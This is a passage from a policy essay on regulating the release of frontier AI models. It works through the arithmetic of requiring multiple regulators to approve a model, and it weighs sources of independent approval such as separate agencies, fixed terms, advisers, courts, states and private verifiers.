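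Without a written standard, though, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. Officials have since written a standard, but it is secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed it for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 groups from the left and right have asked for it to be published. RUSI argues that companies are most exposed when each negotiates alone, because a firm that the government has just labelled a risk has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. A shared standard would give all of them a rule to cite.

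### What another signature buys

Suppose a regulator has a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of refusing a safe one. These figures are invented, and they leave out the developer's own right to stop a release.

Suppose each regulator wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If two regulators must both sign, a dangerous model passes only when both err, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But a safe model needs two correct decisions, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so 19 percent of safe models are refused. If any two of three regulators can approve a model, a wrong result requires at least two errors. The chance that exactly two regulators err is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three err is 0.1 percent. This design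 therefore approves 2.8 percent of dangerous models and refuses 2.8 percent of safe ones.

Now add a 5 percent chance that all the regulators turn lax together, perhaps because one president appoints them all. With two signatures, the chance of a lax approval becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. The other arrangements change in the same way:

| Arrangement | Dangerous model approved, independent errors | Dangerous model approved, with a 5 percent chance of joint laxity | Safe model refused, independent errors |
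| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One regulator | 10 percent | 14.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Two, both must sign | 1 percent | 6 percent | 19 percent |
| Three, all must sign | 0.1 percent | 5.1 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Two out of three | 2.8 percent | 7.7 percent | 2.8 percent |

Adding signatures cannot bring the rate of lax approvals in the middle column below 5 percent. Requiring three signatures instead of two lowers it only from 6 to 5.1 percent, while wrong refusals rise from 19 to 27 percent. Keeping two signatures but halving the chance that the regulators are lax together lowers lax approvals to 3.5 percent and adds hardly any refusals. The regulators' independence therefore matters more than their number.

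Adding regulators can also make each one careless. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, has warned that guards may relax when they expect others to catch an intruder. If each of two regulators became lax 30 percent of the time because it relied on the other, both would pass 9 percent of dangerous models, almost as many as one careful regulator would alone.

Hostility differs from laxity because one hostile regulator with a veto can stop a model. If each regulator has a 5 percent chance of blocking a company's safe model out of hostility, two independent vetoes raise the company's risk to almost 10 percent. Requiring approval from only two of three independent regulators lowers it to 0.7 percent. If all the regulators take orders from the same president, the risk is 5 percent under every arrangement.

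A second veto is worth its drawbacks for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights. A two-out-of-three rule would be better for a hosted service.

### Where independent approvers could come from

*Who Can Say No?* favours several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another, each with some power. The laboratories' voluntary commitments include no such arrangement, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges that they contain no redundancy.

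**Separate agencies.** The NSA and Commerce have different staff and could find different faults in a model, but both answer to the president, so having both review it would help more against honest error than against political pressure. A separate investigator with no power to approve models could also help. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes while another agency certifies the planes, so its investigators don't have to defend their own approval. Foreign regulators are even more independent, and several grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. But the European Commission's decisions on AI models bind companies only in the EU.

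**Fixed terms.** The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, so a president can fill a majority by the middle of the third year without dismissing anyone. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and normally only two of those terms expire in a four-year presidency. An AI commission would need long terms like the Federal Reserve's. Fixed terms protect members only if a president can't remove them early, and Trump removed the NRC's Christopher Hanson before his term ended.

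**Expert advisers.** The Fermi 1 dispute shows why advisers' reports should be public, though an agency may still ignore them. In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether one trial was good enough evidence that Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. A House investigation later found many irregularities in the agency's dealings with the manufacturer, and the public vote had helped bring them to light.

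Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that FDA advisers with financial ties only to the applicant had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for its drug as advisers with no ties. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Since most AI experts have ties to the industry, a regulator could exclude only those with a stake in the applicant. It could also require officials to respond in writing to the committee's advice.

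**Published criteria.** A government can publish its approval rules while keeping its test methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export controls on encryption long used published key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and how long the reviews took. Those figures would help expose favouritism, for instance if one company's reviews always took twice as long as others'. She would also treat a request as approved if officials didn't respond by the deadline.

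Courts are better placed to correct a regulator's hostility than its laxity, because a company that is refused approval has an obvious reason to sue, while nobody may have a clear right to sue over a lax approval until someone gets hurt. Anthropic's lawsuits over its dispute with the Pentagon had mixed results. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently struck down a main designation because it violated the Constitution and the required procedure. An appeals court let a second one stand, so the Pentagon may still remove the company's products. In 1971, however, a citizens' group persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission was neglecting environmental harm. An AI law could give state attorneys general a similar right to challenge an approval.

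A congressional override would be a weak check on a president who had halted a rival's model. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone, so an override would need either two-thirds of both houses or the signature of the president, who would be unlikely to sign. Congress could instead write the original law so that a halt lapses after 90 days unless a court or a new statute extends it. That would put the burden on whoever wants to continue the halt.

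**State regulators.** A state agency doesn't answer to the president, which makes it a useful second or third signer. But giving every state a veto would block too many safe models. If ten states each independently refused 2 percent of safe models by mistake, about 18 percent would be refused by at least one state. States also have their own reasons to be lenient. California's budget, for example, depends heavily on taxes from technology workers and investors. The FRONTIER Act would rule out state approval gates, and a federal law that removed them without creating a federal one would deserve scrutiny as possible corrosive capture.

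**Licensed private verifiers.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. It argues that professions whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers and teachers, might capture a central regulator as easily as the AI industry could. Using several private bodies avoids relying on a single regulator that could be captured, but developers could pick a lenient one, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

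In a trial reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The same method could work for AI verifiers, although there are far fewer of them to choose from. The body that licenses the verifiers should be separate from the regulator that signs approvals, so that a captured regulator cannot take away the license of a verifier it finds too strict.
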